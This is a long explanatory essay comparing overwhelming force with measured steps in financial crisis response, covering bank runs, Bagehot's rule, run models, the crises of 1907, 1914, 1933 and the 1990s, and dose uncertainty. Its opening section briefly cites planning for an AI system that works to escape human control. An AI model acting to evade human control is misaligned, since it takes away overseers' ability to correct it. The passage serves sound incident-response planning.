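# Overwhelming force or measured steps in financial crises, and the lessons for AI emergencies

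## What a financial panic is and what governments can do about it

When a financial crisis begins, officials do not know how big it will get. In August 2008, professional forecasters still expected a modest slowdown of the American economy, according to *Charting the Financial Crisis*, a 2018 collection of data from the Brookings Institution. The worst panic since the 1930s followed a month later. Officials can respond with overwhelming force, which means making an early, credible commitment of more resources than the panic could exhaust. Or they can take measured steps, starting with limited or targeted measures and expanding them only if they prove insufficient.

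Many of the officials who fought the crises of 2008 and 2010–2012 became convinced that overwhelming force works better than measured steps. Their critics answer that limited steps are often enough and that overwhelming force has its own drawbacks. Other economists think a rescue of any size fails unless somebody deals with the banks' losses.

People who plan for emergencies caused by AI systems face a similar choice. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a series of increasingly drastic measures against an AI system that works to escape human control. The most drastic, shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, would almost certainly be a catastrophe in itself. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes escalating before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, inaction is likely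 to lead to severe and irreversible harm, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

### How a run feeds on itself

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, which economists call maturity transformation. A mortgage may run for thirty years, while the depositors who fund it can withdraw their money at any time. This lets savers keep access to their cash while households and firms get long loans. No bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so the arrangement works only as long as few of them want their money on any given day.

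Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, from 2006 to 2014. In *Some reflections on the crisis and the policy response*, Bernanke (2012) argued that a panic can start wherever short-term debt finances long-term assets that are hard to sell. Lenders may run even if they trust the borrower, because they worry that other lenders will run. If all its lenders leave, a bank will close however good its loans are, and the last to leave may not get their money. It can therefore be rational for each lender to join a run even when the run is ruinous for lenders as a group.

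Deposit insurance had largely ended runs by ordinary savers well before 2007. The run of 2007–2008 came mostly from professional lenders, and much of it struck firms outside the regulated banking system, such as investment banks and money market funds (which hold short-term debt and are treated by investors much like bank accounts). An important channel was the repurchase agreement, or repo, a short-term loan secured by securities. According to Brookings, the use of repo funding tripled in the decade before 2008.

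A repo lender protects itself by lending less than the securities are worth, and traders call the difference the haircut. Suppose a dealer holds $100 of mortgage bonds and the haircut is 5 per cent. The dealer borrows $95 and puts in $5 of its own. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 10 per cent, the dealer's $5 is enough for only $50 of bonds, and it has to sell the other half unless it finds more cash. Other dealers are selling for the same reason, so the price drops. A 5 per cent fall in the value of the original $100 of bonds would wipe out the dealer's own money.

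The damage then spreads to firms that had no trouble borrowing. The lower price weakens everyone who owns similar bonds. Lenders see riskier borrowers and more volatile collateral, so they raise haircuts again or stop lending. Bernanke saw this loop "in full force" around the near failure of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 and again that September.

The loop explains why the size of the first loss is a poor guide to the size of the crisis. By contemporary estimates, the subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) outstanding in 2007 came to well under $1 trillion. The fall in technology shares a few years earlier had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, yet the recession that followed was short and mild. Bernanke attributes the difference to who bore the losses. Many kinds of investor shared the losses on shares, whereas the mortgage losses fell on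 firms that had borrowed heavily and for short periods. An official on the first day may therefore face a small loss that sets off a panic or a very large one that doesn't.

### Illiquid or insolvent

A bank is illiquid when its assets are worth more than its debts but it does not have the cash to pay what it owes now. It is insolvent when its debts exceed what its assets are worth, even if it can sell them without haste. A loan can solve only the first problem, by giving an illiquid bank cash until its assets pay out and it can repay the lender. A loan to an insolvent bank lets the first creditors to withdraw get their money and leaves the loss with those who remain, possibly including the public. An insolvent bank needs new capital or has to close.

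A bank might have debts of $94 and loans that will bring in $100 if borrowers pay as expected. In a panic, those loans might sell for only $85, which would make the bank insolvent at market prices. Investors cannot tell from those prices whether it is really insolvent, because most of the people trading are forced sellers. Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury Secretary from 2009 to 2013, wrote in *Are We Safe Yet?* (2016) that fire-sale prices make large parts of the financial system look insolvent when investors use them to judge everyone's assets, and that the process does not correct itself.

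A low price can also be correct. Many American subprime loans were badly made, and Bernanke concedes that to call the crisis purely a panic about liquidity "would be to overstate the case". The true value also depends partly on the government's response. If credit dries up and a deep recession follows, borrowers who would have repaid lose their jobs, and the $85 price turns out to be correct. Judging whether a bank is solvent during a panic therefore partly means predicting what the government will do.

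Charles Goodhart, a British economist and a leading authority on central banking, doubts that anyone can usually tell an illiquid borrower from an insolvent one. In *Myths about the lender of last resort*, Goodhart (1999) calls the belief that this is generally possible a myth. In *Balancing lender of last resort assistance with avoidance of moral hazard*, Goodhart (2017) argues that a borrower that is certain to repay can always borrow at the riskless market rate, so a borrower that cannot raise money has almost always given lenders some reason to doubt its solvency. He adds that those doubts may or may not be well founded.

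The American panic of 1907 shows how uncertainty about solvency can make a panic worse. The country had no central bank. When runs began on several New York banks in October, the Clearinghouse, a private association of banks, examined their books, declared them solvent and offered support, and the runs largely stopped. Depositors then turned on the trust companies, which were less regulated and did not belong to the association. J.P. Morgan and other financiers considered lending to the trusts but declined because, according to *The Crisis as a Classic Financial Panic* (Bernanke, 2013), they could not judge whether the trusts were solvent. The Knickerbocker Trust failed on 22 October, the other trusts dumped assets to pay their depositors, and share prices fell sharply. Morgan's group then organised emergency lending, together with limits on withdrawals. Its earlier caution was reasonable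 by the ordinary standards of a lender, but the run moved too fast for anyone to inspect the trusts first.

### The instruments and who controls them

Governments have six main instruments against a panic. The table puts them in rising order of commitment.

| Instrument | What it does | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate cuts | Make borrowing cheaper throughout the economy | Central bank | Six central banks cut rates together on 8 October 2008 |
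| Lending against collateral | Gives firms cash for assets they cannot sell at a fair price | Central bank | The Fed began lending to investment banks in March 2008 |
| Guarantees | Promise creditors repayment, so that they have less reason to run | Treasury or deposit insurer, under powers from the legislature | The US Treasury backed about $3.2 trillion in money market funds in September 2008 |
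| Asset purchases | Put a buyer into a market full of sellers | Central bank, for assets the law lets it buy; treasury for others, with the legislature's approval | The Fed announced purchases of mortgage securities on 25 November 2008 |
| Public capital | Absorbs losses before they reach creditors | Treasury, with money from the legislature | The US Treasury put $205 billion into 707 banks, starting in October 2008 |
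| Nationalisation | Makes the state the owner, with the losses that follow | Government, under a law that permits it | Britain took over the mortgage lender Northern Rock in February 2008 |

These instruments are ordered by how tightly they bind the public, not by the sums involved. A central bank can reverse a rate cut at its next meeting. A guarantee of trillions may cost nothing if creditors believe it, while a much smaller injection of capital is spent immediately and the state may not recover it. The categories also sometimes overlap. When the Fed opened an $85 billion credit line for the insurer AIG in September 2008, the terms included a 79.9 per cent stake in the company, which looks much more like nationalisation than an ordinary loan.

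Who controls an instrument matters as much as what it costs. A central bank can cut rates or lend within hours, but stronger measures usually need the finance ministry and the legislature's approval. According to Brookings, when the crisis began, American agencies had no authority to put capital into the financial system, guarantee its broader liabilities, or take over a failing firm that was not a bank. In the euro area, one central bank set interest rates and lent to banks, but guarantees and capital had to come from national governments, each with its own parliament.

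Geithner thinks this arrangement is dangerous because runs move faster than legislatures. He would have lawmakers set the terms in advance, as a town council buys fire engines without voting on each fire. After 2008, Congress instead restricted emergency powers. By his account, as of 2016 the Fed could no longer lend to a single firm outside the banking system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, could no longer guarantee banks' other debts. Geithner acknowledges a serious argument for the other side, since a rescue decides who bears losses and which firms survive, and elected representatives have a claim to a say in that. Giving them that say during the crisis causes some delay.

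### Bagehot's rule

Central bankers still cite a rule for lending in a panic, usually summarized as lending freely, at a high rate, on good collateral. Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, set it out in *Lombard Street*, his 1873 book on the London money market. He argued that because the Bank of England kept the country's only real reserve of spare cash, it had to act as what economists now call a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends in a panic when private lenders will not. It should charge a very high rate of interest, he wrote, so that nobody would borrow merely as a precaution, and at that rate it should lend on all good banking securities, "as largely as the public ask for them".

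Supporters of overwhelming force can point out that Bagehot set no limit on how much the Bank of England should lend in a panic. In the panic of 1866, after the finance house Overend, Gurney failed, the Bank started with a reserve of about £5.8 million and lent £13 million of new money within days, until the reserve was gone and the government had to help. Bagehot still thought the lending was right. He reasoned that the Bank would have lost its own deposits if it had refused to lend, and would also have been ruined if it had lent heavily and then stopped. "The only safe plan for the Bank is the brave plan," he wrote. He also wanted the policy known beforehand, since much of the terror came from not knowing what the Bank would do.

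The same chapter also supports the case for measured steps. The Bank was to make no loan on which it would ultimately lose and to refuse bad securities even at the height of the panic, so firms with nothing better to offer would fail. Thomson Hankey, one of the Bank's directors, thought even this was too generous. He called it a "most mischievous doctrine" that the Bank should keep money ready for bankers who had tied up their own. This was an early complaint about moral hazard, the added risk people take when they expect others to bear their losses.

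Historical research gives Hankey only limited support. In *Bagehot for beginners*, Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini found that generous lending on good collateral developed gradually after 1847, well before Bagehot's book appeared, and that the Bank's exposure to defaults fell as the practice spread. However, the Bank's own exposure is an indirect measure of how carefully its borrowers behaved.

The high rate also discourages banks from borrowing, which they may already be reluctant to do. In 2007, banks avoided the Fed's ordinary lending window for fear that borrowing there would make them look weak. Goodhart and Lastra, in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, argue that strict penalties can make last-resort lending unworkable and should apply only after the lending has been in place for a time. In 2008, the Fed set rates low enough to attract borrowers while markets were frozen but high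 enough that they would leave once conditions improved. Bernanke reports that its emergency lending had shrunk drastically by early 2010.

Whether Bagehot's rule is enough depends on how much of the financial system is sound. Bagehot assumed that bad business was a tiny fraction of the whole, so refusing to lend against it would not frighten anyone who mattered. If that holds, lending on good collateral protects nearly everyone, and governments don't need stronger tools. But if lenders doubt the country's largest banks, the rule excludes the firms they are running from. Geithner says this happened in the autumn of 2008, when the Fed also took haircuts on its collateral and creditors kept running because they understood that its loans were not a full guarantee.

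### Timeline, August 2007 to September 2012

Most of the dates up to May 2009 are those that Brookings gives.

- **9 August 2007:** The French bank BNP Paribas freezes three investment funds exposed to American mortgage securities.
- **14 September 2007:** The Bank of England provides emergency credit to Northern Rock.
- **14 March 2008:** JPMorgan Chase comes to the rescue of Bear Stearns with emergency support from the Fed.
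- **7 September 2008:** The US government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee half of American mortgages.
- **15–16 September 2008:** The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy; a day later the Fed opens its credit line for AIG.
- **29 September–3 October 2008:** The House of Representatives rejects the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a $700 billion rescue fund; Congress passes a revised version four days later.
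- **14 October 2008:** The US Treasury announces capital for nine large banks, and the FDIC offers to guarantee new bank debt.
- **7 May 2009:** The Fed publishes the results of "stress tests", estimates of how the 19 largest American bank holding companies would fare in a deeper recession.
- **2–10 May 2010:** Euro-area governments and the International Monetary Fund agree to lend Greece €110 billion, and European governments then set up a wider rescue fund.
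- **26 July 2012:** Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, pledges to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.
- **6 September 2012:** The European Central Bank publishes the terms on which it would buy the bonds of euro-area governments under pressure.

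## The case for overwhelming force

Under Bagehot's rule, the central bank announces its terms and waits for banks to borrow, but banks that fear looking weak may stay away. For that reason, *Stress for Success* (Gorton, 2015) calls the rule "passive and incomplete". Gary Gorton is a Yale economist who studies banking panics and who consulted for a division of AIG until 2008. His essay reviews *Stress Test*, the memoir in which Geithner argues that a government should instead commit so much money that lenders stop wondering whether it will run out.

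Three other American officials hold much the same view: Bernanke; Henry Paulson, who was Treasury Secretary until early 2009; and Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official during the crises of the 1990s who later advised President Obama. In *Firefighting*, Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2019) say the doctrine applies once a crisis is clearly systemic, meaning that it threatens the financial system as a whole. From then on, they argue, doing too little is much more dangerous than doing too much, and acting late causes more trouble than acting early. Half measures "can just pour gasoline on the flames". They want officials to do everything in their power to end the panic, even if that means breaking earlier promises and adding to moral hazard.

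Geithner (2007), in *Reflections on the Asian Financial Crises*, credits Summers with calling this "the Powell Doctrine applied to international finance", after General Colin Powell's rule that a country using military force should use overwhelming force. Geithner used "force" to mean both the amount of money relative to the need and the quality of the policies that came with it. On this definition, a huge loan to a government with no believable plan is not overwhelming force.

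### Why a larger promise can cost less

The economic argument rests on a model of bank runs that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. A hypothetical bank has 100 depositors with $1 each in their accounts. It holds $20 in cash and $80 of loans, which will pay $96 if held to maturity but would fetch only $40 if sold today.

Suppose 20 depositors need their money now. The bank pays them in cash, the loans mature, and the other 80 depositors share $96, or $1.20 each. Anyone who can wait does better by waiting. But if all 100 ask at once, the bank has only its $20 in cash and the $40 from selling its loans, so it can pay 60 people and the last 40 get nothing. A depositor who expects everyone else to run should run too. The loans are equally good in both cases, and only the depositors' expectations differ.

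A run can start when only some depositors withdraw. If the bank can sell its loans piece by piece at the same half price, the depositors who wait still get at least $1 each when 31 others withdraw. When 32 withdraw, those who wait get slightly less than $1, so withdrawing becomes the better choice.

Now suppose the government offers a backstop, a promise to cover any shortfall with up to $20 of public money. If everyone runs, the bank can pay 80 people and 20 still get nothing, so a depositor who expects a full run still has a reason to join it. The promise helps somewhat, because it now takes 46 withdrawals rather than 32 to make waiting a mistake. That might be enough for a modest scare, but in a full run the government loses its $20 and the bank fails anyway.

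A $40 backstop covers the worst case. A depositor who believes in it expects to get at least $1 by waiting, whatever the others do. Nobody then has a reason to run, and the government may never pay anything, so the larger promise can cost less than the smaller one.

This result assumes that depositors believe the promise and that the loans are good. The government loses the whole $40 if depositors run anyway. If the loans were going to pay only $60 at maturity, the bank would be $20 short even if nobody ran, and the government would have to fill the gap.

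Diamond and Dybvig used their model mainly to explain deposit insurance. They also showed that a bank can stop a run without public money by suspending withdrawals once the usual number of people have taken their cash. In the example, the bank would stop paying out after the twentieth withdrawal, and everyone else would get $1.20 later. This works only if the bank knows how many people really need their money. Several episodes that supporters of overwhelming force cite as precedents combined such a halt with a promise.

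### McAdoo and Roosevelt

After the panic of 1907, Congress passed the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, which let banks issue emergency currency against a wider range of assets than usual if the Treasury Secretary declared a crisis. In June 1913, when many businesses were worried about President Woodrow Wilson's plan to cut tariffs, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo announced that he would not hesitate to issue the currency to any qualifying bank that applied.

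No bank took up the backstop McAdoo offered, so he spent nothing. But Silber (2007), in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*, found that railroad shares rose by more than 2.5 per cent the next day, about four times their typical daily movement and their largest gain in the first half of that year. Industrial shares rose by more than 3 per cent. There was no run at the time, however, so the rise shows that investors valued the promise, but not whether it would have stopped a panic.

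A harder test came in the summer of 1914, when war broke out in Europe. Foreigners owned more than $4 billion of American railroad shares and bonds, and could sell them in New York and take the proceeds home in gold. According to Silber, New York's banks would have lost half their reserves if British investors alone had sold 5 per cent of their holdings. The Federal Reserve was not yet operating. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July at McAdoo's request, so that foreigners could not easily sell, and stayed closed for more than four months. In August, McAdoo let banks start issuing the emergency currency.

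The money supply grew at an annual rate of 9.8 per cent over the next three months, whereas it had shrunk at an annual rate of 11.6 per cent in the last three months of 1907. There was no nationwide suspension of withdrawals like the one in 1907, and the United States stayed on the gold standard.

In an interview with Sternbusiness, the magazine of New York University's business school, Silber compares closing the exchange to applying a tourniquet, which stops the bleeding but has to come off. McAdoo planned for the exchange's reopening early. Within weeks he set up a government insurer for ships' cargoes so that exports of cotton and wheat would bring gold back into the country. He also let brokers trade shares in the street beside the closed exchange. He did so many things at once that it is hard to say how much the emergency currency contributed, which is partly why Silber relies on the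 1913 episode.

Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, after a month of runs on American banks. On 6 March, he closed every bank in the country for four days, then extended the closure by three. On 9 March, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, and on 12 March, Roosevelt explained his plan to the public in a fifteen-minute radio address. When banks reopened the next day, depositors stood in line to put their money back. Within two weeks, they had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded.

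Silber argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that the speech worked because a real guarantee backed it. Roosevelt had used the new law to push the Federal Reserve into effectively insuring all deposits in the reopened banks. Gorton regards the Fed's commitment to supply those banks with unlimited currency as the overwhelming force. The closure gave Roosevelt a week to arrange this support. The episode is therefore good evidence for a halt followed by a very large promise, but weaker evidence about what the promise would have done during the run.

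### Mexico and the Asian packages

Geithner and Summers both worked on the rescues of the 1990s, when whole countries owed dollars they could not print. In 1994, Mexico was keeping the peso within a narrow band against the dollar. To keep nervous investors, the government had issued $23 billion of tesobonos, short-term securities linked to the dollar. By December, its foreign currency reserves had fallen from nearly $30 billion to about $5 billion, and it gave up defending the peso. *Between Meltdown and Moral Hazard* (DeLong and Eichengreen, 2001), a history of the Clinton administration's policy, describes a run by investors much like a bank run.

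President Clinton asked Congress for $50 billion of loan guarantees. Congressional leaders agreed, but their members did not, and the weeks of argument unsettled investors further. The administration then drew on a Treasury fund for stabilising currencies. It assembled about $40 billion together with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty, and other contributors. Mexico repaid its American loans with interest, and the United States made a profit. Mexico still went through a deep recession despite the rescue. Output fell by nearly 10 per cent in the year after the third quarter of 1994, although a strong recovery began in 1996.

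The Asian rescues that followed in 1997 had a harder start. In a passage Gorton quotes, Geithner recalls that in Thailand, officials wanted to put enough "money in the window" to look large next to the debts that were vulnerable to a run. DeLong and Eichengreen give figures for a rough comparison.

| Country | Rescue package | Debts that could run | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1995 | About $40 billion | $23 billion of tesobonos | Mexico paid off the tesobonos and needed no second rescue |
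| Thailand, August 1997 | $17 billion | About $50 billion of companies' dollar debt due within a year | The currency kept falling, and Thailand was back at the IMF by late November |
| South Korea, late 1997 | $57 billion | At least $130 billion of short-term foreign debt | The run continued until foreign banks agreed to extend their loans |

Mexico's package was the only one in the table larger than the debts listed beside it, though the comparison leaves out the countries' own reserves and some of Mexico's other debts. In Thailand, any good effect of the package vanished when investors learned that the central bank had already promised to sell $23 billion of its dollars. Indonesia received a package of about $40 billion, but investors doubted that President Suharto would carry out reforms that hurt his family's businesses.

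The Korean package was the largest the IMF had ever led. Euromoney's *Korean rescue is only a start* reported that the US Treasury and the IMF had expected it to let the country borrow again quickly in the international bond markets, but it did not. "What we thought was overwhelming force didn't stop the run," Geithner writes in his memoir, explaining that investors weren't sure the commitment was credible. They had reason to doubt it, since Korea's short-term foreign debt was thought to be about $65 billion but was actually at least twice that. An election was also under way, and nobody knew whether the winner would keep to the programme.

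By Christmas Eve, Korea was close to default. Each dollar the IMF and its partners lent allowed a foreign bank to withdraw one. Officials in the United States, Britain and Germany therefore pressed their countries' large banks to give Korea more time to repay its loans. The IMF and the leading industrial countries offered to speed up their lending if enough banks agreed. Enough did, and the run ended.

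This counts against the view that the answer is simply more money. Officials did the equivalent of getting the toy bank's depositors to agree to wait. But Korea does not prove that a larger package would have failed, and the banks might not have agreed any earlier. DeLong and Eichengreen report that a few foreign banks tried to arrange an extension about a week before Christmas but that their head offices refused.

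Drawing on these cases in his 2007 speech, Geithner said that packages that looked large by past standards were "easily overwhelmed" when investors had no confidence in the recovery plan. He also endorsed a maxim of Ernesto Zedillo, Mexico's president during its crisis, that markets overreact at the start of a crisis, so policy has to overreact too. But the reasoning becomes circular if we call a package overwhelming only when it works, because then no failure can count against the doctrine. To test the doctrine, we need to judge a package's size and credibility from what investors knew before the outcome.

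Economists disagree about how much these experiences shaped the response to 2008. Gorton says they informed Geithner's approach. Stephen Grenville, an economist at the Lowy Institute in Australia, reviewed the same memoir and was disappointed to find that Geithner drew no lessons from the earlier crises and seemed to face each one anew. That may be a fair criticism of the book, but Geithner had already stated the doctrine in his June 2007 speech, seven weeks before BNP Paribas froze its funds.

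### Three further arguments

Supporters also argue that underreacting is a much worse mistake than overreacting. A government that overreacts puts public money at risk, protects some people who deserved to lose and encourages risk-taking later, but Bernanke and colleagues think these harms are small compared with the depression that underreacting may cause. Geithner adds that only the government can step in, because no firm can insure itself against the collapse of the whole system and no private lender can match the state's resources during a panic.

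The strength of this argument depends on how likely a panic is. Suppose a rescue costs 1 and always works, while an unchecked panic costs 20. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a panic is above one in twenty, so an official who is fairly confident that the trouble will pass should still step in. But if only one scare in fifty would become a panic, rescuing everyone in all fifty costs 50 and prevents a single loss of 20. The asymmetry therefore strongly supports using force in a serious crisis, but gives little support for using it in every market fall.

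A second argument is that half measures use up a government's credibility. Summers (2011) made this case about the euro crisis in *The world must insist that Europe act*. He drew on Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and had concluded that American leaders in the Vietnam War kept making the smallest commitment that would avoid imminent disaster and never took the steps they themselves thought might win. Summers saw the same pattern, which he called "grudging incrementalism", in Europe, where emergency summits were becoming more frequent.

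Each inadequate step made investors less likely to trust the next one. Officials had insisted, against the evidence, that Greece could pay all its debts on time. Summers warned that investors would have little faith in the same officials when they said Spain and Italy were sound, even if that claim was reasonable. European regulators had also run stress tests that treated some assets as riskless when insuring them against default cost more than 5 per cent a year. Another column from that summer, Stabroek News' *New, dangerous phase for Europe* (2011), argued that doing more up front would probably cost less in the long run.

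The third argument is that dealing with firms one at a time leads creditors to run from the next-weakest firm. Gorton's research on short-term debt helps explain why. Such debt works like money because lenders accept it without investigating what backs it. Once bad news makes investigation worthwhile, each lender worries that others know more, and they all start looking for the weak firms. If officials rescue or close one bank, creditors learn that it was in trouble and try to work out which bank is next.

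Indonesia had this problem in November 1997. The government closed sixteen troubled banks at the IMF's insistence. It had no deposit insurance, and depositors pulled their money out of other banks. Geithner concluded that officials should never allow the messy collapse of a major firm in a severe crisis unless they can protect the rest of the system's core. He saw the same danger in 2008, when creditors ran on one investment bank after another. A government that can protect the core can also let more individual banks fail, so the doctrine does not require it to save every firm.

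However, when a government protects everyone at once, creditors no longer need to ask which bank is weak, and they start to ask whether the government can pay. The United States clearly could in 2008, but the answer was much less certain for some governments in the euro area.

### When to use force, and how much

Bernanke and colleagues warn of infernos, but they also write that turmoil in financial markets usually burns itself out. Firms fail, prices adjust and life goes on. They say that letting failing firms fail is usually healthy, and that officials who rush to help each time will encourage more reckless bets. They also admit that it is hard to know early on "whether it's just a brush fire or the start of a five-alarm conflagration".

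These concessions leave a tension in the doctrine. Officials should act early, but they should also wait until the crisis is clearly systemic, and by then it may no longer be early. In December 2007, four months after the trouble began, the Fed's policymakers still expected growth to recover gradually. Gorton thought the evidence was clear by August 2008, when he presented his paper "The Panic of 2007" at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole. He suggests that officials may have missed it because they didn't trade in the markets where the run was happening, or because their economic models didn't include panics. If he is right, better information would let officials act sooner without reacting to every scare, but they would still have to decide before everyone agreed.

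Gorton broadly accepts the case for overwhelming force but raises two practical objections. The first is that nobody can say in advance how much is enough. We could calculate that the toy bank needed $40 because we knew every number. In Korea, officials misjudged even the size of the debt by at least half. Early in 2009, Geithner and Summers told President Obama that they might need a second rescue fund on top of the $700 billion Congress had already approved.

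One way around this is to promise an unlimited amount, as the Fed did with currency in 1933. A central bank can do that when the debts are in money it issues. Mexico and Korea could not, because they owed dollars. Draghi's pledge in 2012 also named no sum, but unlike Roosevelt, he faced legal and political questions about whether he could keep it.

Gorton's other objection is that force can come too early. If a government suddenly announces an enormous rescue, investors may conclude that it knows something terrible. A large step may therefore make the government look frightened, whereas Summers argues that a small one may make it look weak. Before the Aldrich-Vreeland Act passed, William Ridgely, the official who supervised national banks, made a similar objection to emergency currency. He called it "a confession of weakness and a danger signal", and expected banks to avoid it until they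 were desperate.

The events of 1913 partly support him. No bank took up McAdoo's offer, perhaps partly because banks feared looking weak. But the offer did not frighten investors, and share prices jumped. A backstop open to every bank may be less alarming than a rescue of one, because it doesn't single anybody out. McAdoo also made his offer when people already knew what was worrying business, whereas on a quiet day they might have wondered why he was making it.

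## The case for measured steps

In ordinary times, central banks move interest rates a little, watch what happens and then move them again, which is almost the opposite of what the doctrine of overwhelming force recommends. Between June 1989 and September 1992, the Fed cut its main rate by 6.75 percentage points in 24 moves, 21 of which were a quarter of a point. In *Gradualism*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor, Bernanke (2004) defended this habit against what he called the "cold turkey" approach, in which officials guess where rates should end up and move them there in one step.

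Supporters of measured steps argue that if officials don't know how strongly their tools will work in a crisis, they should use them sparingly. They also argue that partial help can calm lenders, that generous rescues make the next crisis more likely, and that officials learn something useful by waiting.

### Uncertainty about the dose

The argument from uncertainty goes back to the Yale economist William Brainard. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered an official who knows the goal but not how strongly the policy will work. We can write the outcome as

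y = bx + e

where x is the dose of policy, b is the effect of each unit of it, and e is everything else that affects the outcome, which averages zero and is unrelated to b. The official wants y to equal a target, y*, but knows only that b has an average of b̄ and a variance of σ², which measures how widely it might differ from that average. Suppose the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss, so that missing by 2 is four times as bad as missing by 1. The expected harm is then

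(b̄x − y*)² + σ²x² + the variance of e.

The first term measures how far the policy misses on average. The second is the risk that the policy itself creates, which grows with the dose. The third is the same whatever the official does. The dose that makes the total as small as possible is

x = b̄y*/(b̄² + σ²).

If the target is 10, the average effect is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the best dose is 8. An official who knew the effect was 1 would choose 10.

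Suppose the target is an effect of 10, harm is the square of the miss, and each unit of policy is equally likely to have an effect of 0.5 or 1.5. A dose of 10 produces 5 or 15, which misses by 5 either way, so the expected harm is 25. A dose of 8 produces 4 or 12, which misses by 6 if the policy is weak and by 2 if it is strong, so the expected harm falls to 20.

Bernanke compared the official to a golfer who is leading on the last hole of a miniature golf tournament but has to use an unfamiliar putter. The golfer will win with a few short putts but could lose by hitting one wild shot. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, similarly advised in 2018 that someone unsure of a medicine's strength should "start with a somewhat smaller dose", a line that Banque de France quotes. In a financial rescue, too large a dose might mean guaranteeing debts when creditors weren't going to run, or putting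 public capital into banks that could have raised their own.

The result depends on overshooting and undershooting doing equal harm. Bernanke pointed this out himself by moving the hole in his golf example to the top of a slope. If the ball doesn't reach the top, it rolls back and out of bounds, so a golfer with an unfamiliar putter should putt harder than usual.

Suppose, in the example above, that a panic ends only if the outcome reaches at least 10, and any shortfall causes extra harm of K. The dose of 8 now fails half the time. To be sure of success, the official needs a dose of 20, because a weak policy turns 20 into 10. If the policy turns out to be strong, that dose produces 30, a very large overshoot, but it is still the better choice if K is more than 360. In that case, the uncertainty that lowered the best dose from 10 to 8 now raises it from 10 to 20. If K is below 360, the cautious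 dose is still best, so a tipping point justifies the larger dose only when falling short causes a lot of extra harm.

Some kinds of uncertainty call for stronger action even without a tipping point. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, showed that a central bank may need to respond more aggressively when it doesn't know how persistent inflation is. If next year's inflation will be this year's multiplied by an unknown number, the more inflation the bank leaves in place, the wider the range of possible outcomes next year. Acting more forcefully now narrows that range. Söderström found that uncertainty about the other parts of the model still favours caution. A run may resemble the inflation case, because each day's withdrawals frighten an unknown number of other lenders, and officials who stop only half of the run can't predict how many more withdrawals the rest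 will cause.

People also react to a central bank's caution. According to Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), a bank that holds back because it is uncertain ends up having to move interest rates just as far as it otherwise would, with inflation further from its target. If people need time to learn how large the original shock was, the bank can begin cautiously, but it must eventually set the same rate.

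Bernanke concluded that uncertainty has no general implication for how fast officials should act, although studies of realistic economic models usually favour gradual changes. In 2001, the Fed cut rates faster than normal because it feared that doing too little might let the economy slide towards falling prices. Powell made a similar exception in 2018, promising that the Fed would "do whatever it takes" if a crisis threatened (Torres, 2018, *Powell Doctrine Emerges as Fed Chief Debuts at Jackson Hole*). Brainard's principle is therefore more useful when trouble is mild or ambiguous than once a run has begun.

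### Help that covers only part of the gap

In the example of the bank with 100 depositors, a backstop that covered half the worst-case shortfall still left people a reason to join a full run. Similarly, some economists argued that the IMF could stop a run on a country only if it had enough money to fill any possible gap. In *International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* (2003), an early version of their 2006 article, Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini show that this conclusion depends on all lenders having exactly the same information.

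In their model, foreign fund managers have made short-term loans to a country, which has invested the money. Each manager sees a slightly different estimate of what the investments will pay and decides whether to renew the loan or withdraw. The IMF has its own estimate and lends only if it expects to get its money back.

In a scaled-up version of one of their numerical examples, the country owes $120 and has $20 in cash and $100 in investments. For each $1 it raises by selling investments early, the country gives up $1.25 of later income. If no lender withdraws, the country can pay its debts as long as the investments eventually bring in $100. If everyone withdraws, it has to raise $100 early, so the investments need to have been on track to bring in $125. If they are on track to bring in between $100 and $125, the country survives if lenders stay and fails if they all leave.

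Suppose first that everybody knows exactly what the investments will pay. With a $40 loan from the IMF, the country has to sell less in a run, and the danger range shrinks to between $100 and $115. Both outcomes are still possible inside that range, and the theory doesn't predict which one will happen. The range disappears only when the IMF can lend the full $100.

Small differences in information change this. A lender whose own figures look terrible leaves whatever the others do. One with slightly better figures knows that some of the others have probably seen terrible ones and will leave, so it leaves too. Lenders with excellent figures stay regardless, which makes it safer for others to stay. Together, these effects produce a single cut-off, below which lenders leave and above which they stay.

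A simplified calculation shows what partial support can do if lenders are certain the IMF will provide it. Suppose a lender loses as much by staying in a country that defaults as it gains by staying in one that survives. A lender at the cut-off between staying and leaving then thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and half the lenders leave a country on the edge of default. They withdraw $60, which is $40 more than the country has in cash, and the early sales waste $10, so the country fails if its investments would pay less than $110. A $20 loan lowers that figure to $105, and a $40 loan lowers it to $100, below which the country is insolvent anyway. The $40 loan therefore prevents every avoidable failure, even though a full run would leave a gap of $100.

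Partial support does less when lenders are more afraid. Corsetti and colleagues' example assumes that a lender loses ten times as much by staying in a country that defaults as it gains by staying in one that survives. In the simplified calculation, ten of every eleven lenders then leave a country on the edge of default. The country fails below about $122, and a $40 loan lowers that threshold only to about $112. Preventing every avoidable failure would take about $89, close to the full gap.

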